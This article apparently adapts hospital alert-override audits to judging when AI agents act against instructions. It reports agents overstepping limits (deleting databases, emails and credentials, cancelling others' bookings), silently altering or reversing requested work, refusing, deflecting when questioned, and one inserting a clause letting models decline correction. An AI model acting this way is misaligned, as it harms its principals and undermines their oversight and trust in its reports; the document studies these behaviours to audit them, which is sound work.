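# Measuring whether an AI agent's overrides of human instructions are warranted

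## Alert overrides in medicine and instruction overrides by AI agents

An override is the act of going ahead against a warning or an instruction. In hospitals, software logs an override when it warns a doctor about an order and the doctor places the order anyway. For some two decades, researchers have counted how often clinicians dismiss these warnings and judged whether they were right to. AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision, produce a similar event when they act against a person's instructions. Researchers could use the same method to judge agents' overrides, although no published study appears to have done so in full.

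Suppose a patient taking warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, develops an infection, and the doctor orders the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole. An on-screen alert warns that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. The doctor cuts the warfarin dose, schedules extra blood tests and confirms the order. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) treat this as a classic interaction and accept either avoiding the antibiotic or lowering the warfarin dose and testing more often.

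Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy the customer database without deleting anything, and the agent deletes 400 entries that look like duplicates. Like the doctor, the agent received a message against a course of action, had other relevant information, and went ahead. Both may have been right about the facts, but the doctor used an override button that the hospital provides, whereas the shop owner gave the agent no permission to override the instruction.

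Real cases can do more harm than 400 duplicates. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of ways agents fail their users, includes a coding agent from Replit that ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze on changes. A company founder who was using the agent reported that it had deleted a production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

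### Alerts, overrides and override reasons

The warning on the doctor's screen comes from a clinical decision support system. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, defines this as any system meant to improve decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The system compares an order with the patient's electronic record to check for allergies, drug interactions and excessive doses. It can also detect omissions, such as a missing prescription for a drug to prevent blood clots after a joint replacement. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals had electronic records with some form of decision support.

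An alert is a message that appears when an order breaks one of the system's rules. Usually the clinician can accept the alert, by changing or cancelling the order, or override it. Hospitals seldom use hard stops, which are alerts that a clinician cannot dismiss alone. Clinicians routinely override alerts. Wright and colleagues gathered the roughly 3.1 million drug-interaction alerts that ten US sites displayed in 2016 and found that clinicians had overridden 91% of them.

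Many systems then ask for an override reason, which the clinician picks from a list or types in. The reason documents that the prescriber knew of the danger, and it may save the pharmacist a phone call. Asking for one also makes the prescriber justify the decision and gives the hospital data for fixing bad alerts. Wright and colleagues found 177 different reasons on offer at the ten sites, with three at one site and a hundred at another. Three groups of reasons, "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk", accounted for 78% of the overrides that came with a reason.

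Clinicians override alerts for several reasons, not only because they think the computer is wrong. *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) sorts these reasons into six domains: the recommendation does not apply to the patient, it arrives at a bad moment, the recipient doubts the evidence, the recipient worries about the effect on the patient's health, the patient wants something else, or the advice is impractical. A doctor can agree with an alert and still override it because the patient cannot afford the alternative it recommends.

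Agents sometimes give reasons as well. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been ordered to "stand down" from installing a tool. After someone forwarded it routine content about the tool, the agent installed it. In a debrief, it rated the benefits so high that "it surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". On a hospital's list of override reasons, this would be "benefit outweighs risk". The resemblance is limited because a doctor gives a reason while placing the order, whereas the agent gave this one after the event. The agent was also under a general instruction to be resourceful before asking, and nothing in the software ranked that instruction below the specific prohibition. The paper therefore treats the episode as a real ambiguity that the agent resolved wrongly, rather than as plain defiance of a single clear rule.

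### What an audit measures

A 2018 audit by Nanji, Seger, Slight and colleagues shows the method well. They first counted overrides over three years of medication alerts for inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, and found that clinicians had overridden 73.3% of the allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. A physician and a pharmacist then graded overrides against criteria drawn from published data and guidelines, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 such studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020). The graders judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate.

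The nearly 340,000 overridden alerts came from a single institution with an older ordering system built in-house, and PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) warns that the results may not apply to commercial software. The override rate also depends on which alerts one counts. Poly and colleagues, who list all six of the study's alert types, put the rate at 46.2%.

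The audit's two measures, how often clinicians override alerts and how often those overrides are appropriate, can be unrelated. At the 793-bed hospital, clinicians overrode 81.9% of allergy alerts, and the reviewers judged 96.5% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode fewer of the interaction alerts, 68.2%, but the reviewers judged only 62.0% of those overrides appropriate. When an alert proposed a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, the reviewers judged 2.2% of the overrides appropriate.

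An earlier outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues gives a starker comparison. It covered 157,483 alerts on about two million orders, and reviewers read the charts behind 600 of the overrides. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that they found 53% appropriate overall. Clinicians had overridden allergy and kidney alerts at nearly the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone would not have shown a manager that most of the allergy alerts deserved dismissal and most of the kidney alerts did not.

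So an override rate alone does not show whether the overrides were right. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, also object to treating overrides as failures. They imagine three clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's blood results and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training declines because he has never started anyone on the drug and does not trust himself to do it. A third clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. Only the internist's response provides any information about the recommendation. Singh and colleagues propose a statistical model for separating such cases but have not yet reported tests of it. The same problem arises with AI agents, since one that follows every instruction will look well behaved until someone gives it a bad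 one.

### Two ways of reversing the roles

In hospitals, software issues alerts and clinicians override them. These roles can be reversed for an AI agent in two ways, which lead to different measurements.

In the first reading, the agent corresponds to the clinician and the human's instruction to the alert. The shop owner's "do not delete anything" corresponds to the warning about warfarin, and the deletion corresponds to the confirmed order. An auditor finds cases where the agent acted against an instruction, has experts review them, and calculates how often the agent was wrong. All three steps depend on this reading.

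In the second reading, the agent takes the place of the alerting computer and interrupts or blocks the human. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of medical software that should alert a physician who prescribes a seemingly wrong dose. Coding agents that ask for permission before they run a command interrupt people similarly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of such requests. Like an override rate, this figure is hard to interpret by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. In an experiment that replaced one of the prompts with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less vigilant than usual. Anthropic published the numbers to support replacing the prompts with an automatic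 check. Hard stops and alert fatigue, in which too many warnings wear down people's responses, belong to this second reading.

One event can fall under both readings. Mirsky's main example is a guide dog trained to refuse a command to walk into traffic. When the dog refuses, it overrides an instruction, and its handler faces something like a hard stop. An evaluator using the first reading would ask whether the dog was right, while one using the second would ask how repeated refusals affect the handler's attention or trust in the dog.

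### Where agents differ from clinicians

A clinician has the professional authority to override an alert, because the alert is advice and the prescriber remains responsible for the patient. An AI agent has only the authority granted by its principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. Developers' rules tend to state this limit explicitly. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written specifications of their behaviour, includes an example of a good and a bad answer. The good answer describes AI systems that follow human direction and offer helpful context, while the bad one describes systems that gradually take over decisions as their judgement improves.

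Mirsky wants agents to have more latitude than this, arguing that strict obedience can be counterproductive or unsafe. The disagreement is narrower than it looks because the examples differ. The guide dog disobeys to prevent an injury and was given permission in advance through its training, while the system in the SpecEval example overrides people's choices because it has calculated a better one. An agent can therefore be right about the facts and still make an unwarranted override, as the shop owner's agent did even if all 400 entries were duplicates. The medical audits had little need for a category for such overrides because they could assume that clinicians had the right to override alerts.

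An auditor who has kept the instructions and a copy of the working environment can also rerun an agent many times from the same point, and so estimate how often it overrides instructions in that situation. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, for example, Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 attack scenarios ten times. A hospital chart can show only that a clinician overrode an alert once, because the clinician cannot face the same patient and alert again with no memory of the first time.

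The last difference is that a large share of medical alerts deserve to be overridden, while most instructions to agents are presumably sound. At one academic medical centre in the review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 96.2% of alerts and reviewers found 84.5% of the overrides appropriate, so clinicians rightly overrode about 81 of every 100 alerts. The same calculation for Nanji and colleagues' inpatients gives about 44. Neither figure is exactly a count of useless alerts, because an alert can be worth reading even when the doctor is right to override it, as with the warfarin patient. The assumption about instructions rests on ordinary experience rather than a count, but people would have little use for an agent whose principals were usually mistaken.

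### Errors and base rates

A few terms from medical testing help explain why this difference matters. We can treat each override as a positive test result, a finding that the instruction was unsound, and set aside the question of authority for now. A false positive is an override of a sound instruction. A false negative is a failure to override an instruction that the agent should have declined or questioned. Sensitivity is the share of unsound instructions that the agent overrides. Positive predictive value is the share of its overrides that are of unsound instructions. The base rate is the share of all instructions that are unsound or, with alerts, the share of all alerts that are relevant.

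Alerts can also be false positives, warning of a danger that is not there. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how these alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss true warnings. Overriding a false-positive alert is correct, so the term "false positive" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the alert or the override.

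Suppose a clinician and an agent are equally good judges, each overriding 90% of the messages they should override and 10% of those they should not. The clinician should override 800 of 1,000 alerts because they are irrelevant, and the agent should override 10 of 1,000 instructions because they are unsound. These numbers are invented, though 800 in 1,000 is close to the 81 in 100 above.

| | Clinician, 1,000 alerts | Agent, 1,000 instructions |
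|---|---|---|
| Messages that deserve an override | 800 | 10 |
| Correct overrides | 720 | 9 |
| Messages that deserve compliance | 200 | 990 |
| Mistaken overrides | 20 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 97% | 8% |

In general, if $b$ is the share of messages that deserve an override, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the share of sound messages that the judge overrides by mistake, then

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

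The clinician and the agent are equally skilled, but the clinician is nearly always right to override and the agent is nearly always wrong. For half of the agent's overrides to be correct at this base rate, it could mistakenly override at most about 0.9% of sound instructions, roughly an eleventh of the error rate in the example. A tendency to override that would be unremarkable on a hospital ward would make an agent unusable.

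The 60% that Nanji and colleagues found is a positive predictive value in this sense. To calculate the clinicians' sensitivity, reviewers would also have to grade the alerts that clinicians accepted, because they may have accepted some that they should have overridden. An audit that starts from a list of overrides doesn't include those alerts.

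## Finding and recording overrides by AI agents

Researchers who study alert overrides in hospitals start with the software's existing log of each warning, the doctor's response and any reason the doctor gave. The log doesn't show whether anyone read a warning, but it includes every override.

Agents produce no such list, because an instruction to an agent is a sentence in a conversation and the agent can act against it without pressing an override button. Most agent software does keep a trace, a log of the messages, the model's intermediate text and each call to a tool such as a file editor or an email account. Even a complete trace may have no entry labeled "override", so an auditor has to find overrides by deciding what the instruction permitted and comparing that with what the agent did.

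### Forms of override

Open refusal is the easiest form of override to find, because the agent tells the person who asked that it will not do the task.

In altered execution, the agent does the task but visibly changes it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to summarise documents whose main claim, such as health misinformation, conflicted with what the models had learned. They sorted the results into eight kinds. Some summaries reported the claim as written and added a separate disclaimer, which the researchers accept as faithful. Others weakened "confirmed" to "alleges", or inserted a word that was not in the source, such as "debunked".

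In silent substitution, the agent delivers its own version as though it were the one the person requested. In the most extreme case, a summary reports the opposite of what the document says without disclosing the change, so only someone who checks the document will notice. Models differed sharply in which form of override they produced. On safety-related documents with a conflicting claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim 1.3% of the time, while one version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed it 46.9% of the time. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss all of Tulu-3's reversals.

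An agent can also do everything the person asked and then do more than the request covered. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agent products a casual request to tidy a folder. The folder contained two junk files, two project files and a file named .env.old, which held the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four products deleted that file, crossing a limit that the request implied but didn't state.

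The last form of override is continuing after a stop command. Timing matters more for this form than for the others, because an agent cannot override a command that has not yet reached it.

Any of these forms except open refusal can be silent, but the agent can also disclose what it did. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an agent that discovered that a gym's booking site would let it cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the person at the top of a waiting list, then told its user that they had moved up from fourth place to third. The agent disclosed what it had done, which went well beyond its scope unless the user had asked for it.

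### Overriding an instruction and losing it

An agent overrides an instruction only if it had the instruction when it acted. If it misunderstood the request, or the request had dropped out of its working memory, that is a different failure and needs a different fix. A widely reported incident from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes commands through messaging apps. After it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, she gave it access to her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails. A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue asking what was going on at 6:00 pm, telling it not to do that at 6:01, and ordering it to stop at 6:02 and again,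 in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage vary. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The agent later wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says more cautiously that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete them.

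Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process at once, the agent software replaces the older part with a shorter version. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said her original instruction was lost as a result. If so, the first deletions were not overrides, because the model no longer had the instruction.

Some of the evidence points the other way. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question repeated the instruction, so the answer doesn't show whether the model still had it during the deletions. Yue was also unsure of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as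 saying that she had removed all the "be proactive" lines she could find in the agent's settings, but might have missed one. A leftover line would have given the agent a competing instruction.

The stop commands need a separate explanation, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. If the model received them and kept deleting, it overrode them. But they may have waited in a queue until the agent finished what it was doing. The incident could therefore have involved a lost instruction followed by several overrides, or no override. To tell which, an auditor would need a copy of exactly what the model received before each command it issued.

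Even when that copy contains an instruction, the agent may have failed to take it into account. The agent's own text can help show whether it did. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines agents that recommended suppliers without a certification that a regulation required. In 96.0% of 6,743 rule-breaking trials, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so the agent had not lost it. Sometimes the agent presented its recommendation as an override, and sometimes it named the rule and recommended an uncertified supplier without addressing the conflict. In the other 4.0%, it argued from cost, quality or delivery alone, and a reviewer can't tell whether it dismissed the rule or overlooked it. Models that broke the rule less often were not more open about breaking it. Mistral Small ranked second for compliance but had the highest share of silent violations, at 7.4%.

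Paired tests are another way to rule out inability. Zahraei and colleagues produced 940 documents in two versions, identical except for the main claim, which the models accepted in one version and rejected in the other. Every model summarised the acceptable versions almost perfectly, so difficulty with the task could not explain its failures on the others. Models with alignment training summarised the rejected versions faithfully less often, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. An auditor could adapt the design to agents by rerunning a task with an instruction of similar length and difficulty that the agent has no apparent reason to resist. If the agent reliably follows the substitute but breaks the original, forgetting is a poor explanation for the override.

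### Counting actions beyond authorisation

A benchmark can avoid some of this investigation by defining the limits of the agent's authorization before it starts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with AuthorizationBench. The paper contrasts AuthorizationBench with benchmarks that score an agent by the consequences of its actions. It includes among these *ROGUE* (Tien and colleagues, 2026), a study of misaligned behaviour during ordinary computer use.

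Each task in AuthorizationBench has an authorisation contract

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O}),$$

where $I$ is the principal's instruction in ordinary language, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of criteria for completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of actions outside the authorisation. A run is complete if it meets at least one criterion in $\mathcal{C}$. It is out of authorisation if the agent performs at least one action in $\mathcal{O}$. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts the principal's code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix has completed the task and exceeded its authorisation.

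The researchers began with 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, taken from social media, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a working task, then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to make 242 more, for a total of 286. The test environment never blocks the forbidden action, and the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated principal is available throughout and rejects any forbidden action the agent proposes, but does not volunteer where the boundary lies.

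Zhang and colleagues ran every task on four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step as an agent). This made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. A language model judged the runs, and humans checked a sample. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

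Task success did not predict whether agents stayed within their authorisation. Agents exceeded it in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs they completed, and the published figures imply about the same rate in the runs they failed to complete. Across the 24 configurations, the completion rate and the out-of-authorisation rate were uncorrelated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of their tasks, but their out-of-authorisation rates were at opposite ends of the range. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

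In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction in their environment (17.6%). An auditor who searched only for signs of tampering would therefore miss many oversteps.

The 19.2% does not establish how often agents exceed their authorisation in everyday use, though Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect it to happen in one. Every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and the designers built a source of pressure into each, so the rate for everyday requests could be much lower. The count also misses some violations, because the judge checks only for the actions in $\mathcal{O}$. An agent that avoids the forbidden forum post but wipes an unrelated folder counts as within its authorisation.

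The benchmark also does not distinguish overriding an instruction from losing it. The paper opens with an imaginary user whose agent archives and deletes emails when she had asked only for suggestions, much as Yue's did. The scoring counts the deletion whether the agent ignored the request or no longer had it. Each run is limited to five minutes, though, so few of the agents can have had a conversation long enough to lose an instruction the way Yue described.

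Qu and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. They count an action as "overeager" if it falls outside what the prompt authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads a sensitive location such as a folder of access keys. They included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one.

Their main result is that the agents they tested overstepped more often when the prompt didn't state the scope of the user's consent. They wrote each scenario in two versions, identical except that one included a block stating that scope. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of a set of paired scenarios with the block and 17.1% without it. Removing the block raised the rate for every model they compared across products, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

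This suggests that agents overstep more often by guessing wrongly at unstated limits than by defying stated ones. The two need to be counted separately. A tester who spells out the boundary measures whether the agent obeys it, but learns little about how the agent behaves for the many users who leave it unstated.

The choice of harness, the product around the model, mattered even more in this study. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses. Zhang and colleagues found much smaller differences, with averages between 18.1% and 19.7% for their three harnesses, one of which was also OpenHands. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Until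 the reason is known, an auditor should record the harness and its permission settings along with the model's name.

*SNARE* (2026), which studies the same problem, reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, based on 10,000 runs on four agents and five models. This is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but probably by coincidence. *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to elicit overeager behaviour, so its rate depends on how well the adaptation works.

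### Silent changes in written work

A list of forbidden actions is little help in finding overrides when the agent is writing a document, because an agent that softens a contract clause uses the same tools in the same order as one that writes the clause as instructed.

In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) looked for such changes in business writing. He gave 15 models the same 145 work orders, for 2,175 evaluations in all. The orders included drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy and updating a company's internal software interface. Models could disagree as long as they kept their suggestions separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered what the user had asked for without flagging the change. He co-founded Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses and so competes with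 the developers of some of the models in the test.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest override rate, at 42.8% of prompts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 29.7%, Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. The 13 models from outside the Claude family averaged 5.8%. These rates are based on all 145 prompts, including those with incomplete results. Excluding the incomplete cases raises the two Claude rates to 46.3% and 35.8%. Override rates were highest in legal work, at 70.8% for the two Claude models together and 19.9% for the rest. The relative gap was wider in personnel work, at 66.7% against 5.1%.

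AlShikh then challenged the Claude models on 65 of their overrides, over four turns. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions make it less likely that the edits were slips, but the models made them after the event and under repeated pressure, like the answer Yue got from OpenClaw.

The work orders are lawful and clear by design, so every silent override in this study is unwarranted by the study's standard. AlShikh therefore estimated $f$ in the earlier formula, the share of sound instructions that a model overrides by mistake, but only for silent overrides. The study provides no information about the sensitivity, $s$.

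Even so, the size of $f$ matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one instruction in 100 is unsound and the model overrides 90% of those. About 14% of its overrides would be correct if $f$ is 5.8%, but only about 2% if $f$ is 42.8%. The real percentages could be higher if AlShikh's prompts provoke more overrides than a normal day's work.

Studies of silent changes also differ from AuthorizationBench on whether more capable models override more. In the summarising experiment by Zahraei and colleagues, the gap between acceptable and conflicting documents grew from 7.2 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 26.1 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points. The researchers argue that larger models hold firmer beliefs, detect conflicts more reliably and have had stronger training against passing on objectionable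 claims, so they do not attribute the pattern to size alone.

Their comparison of training stages supports the last point. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, the gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The failure also took a different form. On safety-related documents, reversals with no signal rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while visible hedging barely changed.

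Both results can be right. Zahraei and colleagues chose documents that conflict with a model's beliefs or safety training, whereas most of AuthorizationBench's tasks involve practical decisions, such as whether to post a reply or delete a file. Task completion is also only a rough measure of capability, and three of the four models in AuthorizationBench scored nearly the same on it. The safest interpretation is that capability does not protect against overrides, and that more capable models may need closer auditing in some kinds of work.

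### Searching traces for overrides

Outside a benchmark, nobody has listed the forbidden actions in advance. Many organisations check an agent's work by its result, but an agent can produce a good result while violating an instruction. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use software tools to carry out delegated tasks, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the system's final state and the agent's final response, but failed because the agent had violated an instruction.

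*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that searches traces for such violations. It converts a trace into a standard format containing the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set the agent up), the list of tools and the messages. A language model extracts rules from the prompt, such as a ban on subjective comments or a requirement to check a customer's identity before changing an account. Other language models, acting as judges, then look through the trace for evidence on each rule and give scores out of 100.

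The researchers tested AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. In one trace, a customer with seven flight reservations asks the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two, and the benchmark awards full marks. AgentPex gives the trace 85. It flags four stylistic lapses, including a remark that the new itinerary "makes more sense", and four occasions when the agent wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited. It also flags the agent's failure to check that the cancellations had gone through.

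The last of these flags shows why someone has to review the tool's findings. The missing check was part of a plan that AgentPex itself had predicted for the task, so the agent may not have broken any instruction. A trace also can't show that disobedience was willful, though the paper's title uses that word. Sharma and colleagues count as "willful disobedience" cases where an agent follows its instructions early on and drifts later, but forgetting would produce the same pattern.

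AgentPex extracts only the rules that the prompt states explicitly. This keeps it from inventing prohibitions, but it would probably miss an unstated limit, such as the one that protected the credentials file in Qu and colleagues' folder. For the airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its actions. An override rate therefore depends heavily on its denominator. One violation in this trace gives a rate of 100% per run but less than 1% per rule. AuthorizationBench counts runs and AlShikh counts prompts, so their percentages aren't comparable with a rate per rule.

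Any search of this kind also needs a complete record of the agent's actions. Qu and colleagues found that monitoring the command line misses file reads and edits that coding agents make with internal tools. They recorded both the shell commands and the agent's event stream, and compared the files before and after each run.

Even a complete trace may not contain the reason for an override. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the programmer Ryan Lundqvist describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write prompts for training material that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases (Lundqvist, 2026, *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*). The agent added a clause saying that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. Lundqvist questioned the agent after the training had no effect on the behaviour that the clause concerned, although the same technique worked for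 other beliefs. The agent acknowledged the clause, said that neither its notes nor the transcript contained a reason for it, and suggested that it had probably copied a common phrase. Lundqvist calls the evidence highly anecdotal. A reviewer with the full trace could confirm that the clause was not in the request, but could not tell whether the override was deliberate or careless.

### The minimum record for an audit

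These cases suggest that an audit record should contain seven things. The list is an inference from the studies above, not an established standard. The right-hand column applies it to Yue's inbox.

| Item | What to keep | In the OpenClaw incident |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The wording and time of each instruction in force, including standing ones | Yue published her request, but was unsure whether a "be proactive" line remained |
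| Context visible to the agent | The exact text the model received before it acted | Missing from the public accounts |
| Action | Every command and every change to files or accounts | Partly visible in a screenshot |
| Disclosure | What the agent told the principal, and when | The commands appeared in the chat as the agent ran them |
| Stated reason | Any reason given before or during the act, separate from later explanations | The admission came afterwards |
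| Reversibility | Whether the principal could undo the act, and for how long | The agent trashed and archived mail, which people can often recover |
| Reachability of the principal | Whether the agent could have asked first | Yue was sending it messages at the time |

Of the items to record, ordinary logs are most likely to lack the visible context, which is the input the model received. A chat history shows everything Yue typed, but it no longer matches that input after compaction, when the agent software shortens the conversation. The software has to save the model's input at each step, or at least whenever it compacts the conversation. Rerunning the agent from the same point also requires this saved copy.

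The software also has to keep this record for runs in which nothing seems to have gone wrong, because silent overrides look like normal work. So do missed overrides, in which the agent followed an instruction it should have questioned.

The record of an override needs a separate entry for whether the agent could reach the person it was working for, because that affects what else it could have done. AuthorizationBench's simulated principal always answers, and agents that consulted it before finishing overstepped less often. Many real agents work when nobody is there to answer. Goldman describes people who leave theirs running overnight to sort files, draft plans and book travel. An agent that meets a doubtful instruction during the night can comply, override or wait, and a reviewer needs to know whether waiting until morning would have done any harm.

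## What makes an override warranted

An auditor who finds an override needs a standard for judging whether it was warranted. Hospital researchers write a set of criteria for each type of alert. Poly and colleagues report that all 23 studies in their review did this, drawing on guidelines, earlier publications and clinical experience, but their summary of the studies lists no criteria for 11 of them.

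It is best to settle the criteria before the main review, so that reviewers can't adjust them to suit a particular clinician. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) adapted criteria from earlier research to local practice at two Saudi hospitals and developed them further on a pilot sample of 100 alerts. Two pharmacists then applied them to 307 overrides.

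### Written criteria in medicine

Medical criteria can be very specific. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. A physician and a pharmacist first screened out dangerous combinations, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply. The researchers then checked the other 338 overrides against the reason the doctor had given. Three of their criteria were:

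- If the doctor had written "will monitor as recommended", the chart had to show an order for the right test within a set time. The limit was three days for methotrexate and three weeks for the clotting test that warfarin patients need.
- If the doctor had written that the patient already tolerated the combination, five half-lives of the newer drug had to have passed. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug. With regular doses, the amount in the body levels off after about five half-lives, so by then the patient has experienced the combination at nearly full strength.
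- If the doctor had written "no reasonable alternative", the evidence had to suggest that no drug in the same class was safer, or the doctor had to have monitored the patient or adjusted the dose appropriately.

The share of overrides that count as warranted depends on whether doctors must also have taken the precautions they promised. The first screening passed 338 of the 496 overrides, or 68.2%. Slight and colleagues then checked the charts and found that doctors had carried out the intended action in 214 of those 338 cases, including only 43 of the 121 in which they had promised to monitor. If a warranted override has to include the promised precaution, the share that passes falls to 43% of the original 496. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so neither percentage describes a typical doctor.

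This kind of criterion transfers easily to agents. If an agent says it will back up a database before deleting entries, a reviewer can check the trace for the backup.

### Being right and being entitled

The rest of the medical standard is harder to transfer, because it assumes that the clinician is allowed to override the alert. Every override in the study of the Harvard practices was one that the hospital allowed. If an interaction was life-threatening, the software required the doctor to stop one of the drugs before going on. If it was serious but less extreme, the doctor could override the alert by choosing a reason.

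Instructions to agents seldom come with such tiers. A reviewer has to judge whether the agent was right about the instruction and whether it was entitled to act on its view without asking first. The agent was right if the evidence available at the time supported its judgement, whatever happened afterwards.

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to email a newsletter to her customers at noon. The newsletter offers a coat for €4. The agent suspects she meant €40 and holds the email back. Whether this override is warranted depends on what the agent's files contain and what the owner has told it about delays.

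| | The owner has told the agent to hold any mailing that seems to have a pricing error | The owner has told the agent never to delay a mailing without asking her |
|---|---|---|
| The price list says €40, and nothing mentions a sale | Right and entitled: warranted | Right but not entitled: unwarranted |
| A note in the agent's files announces a clearance sale at €4 | Wrong but entitled: unwarranted | Wrong and not entitled: unwarranted |

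The three unwarranted overrides need different remedies. An agent that was entitled to hold the email but missed the note about the sale needs to check its files more carefully. An agent that was right about the price but had no permission to delay needs to message the owner. Training this second agent to spot pricing errors more accurately would not help, and might make it more willing to act alone.

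Sometimes one fact bears on both questions. If the owner had said "I've checked the prices, send it as it is", her words would limit what the agent may do and would also be evidence that €4 is the real price.

### The case for and against overriding

Researchers disagree most about cases where an agent makes the right decision without the authority to make it. Zhang and colleagues, who built AuthorizationBench, hold that exceeding authorisation is a failure whatever the outcome. Their paper opens with an imaginary case in which an agent deletes only promotional emails from a user's inbox. The user loses nothing important, but they still count the deletions as a breach. They borrow the argument from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal) and treats staying within the delegated scope as the most basic duty. A breach weakens the principal's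 control and trust, and the principal may have to answer for what the agent did. In their benchmark, 36.6% of the oversteps occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so an audit that looked only for damage would miss them.

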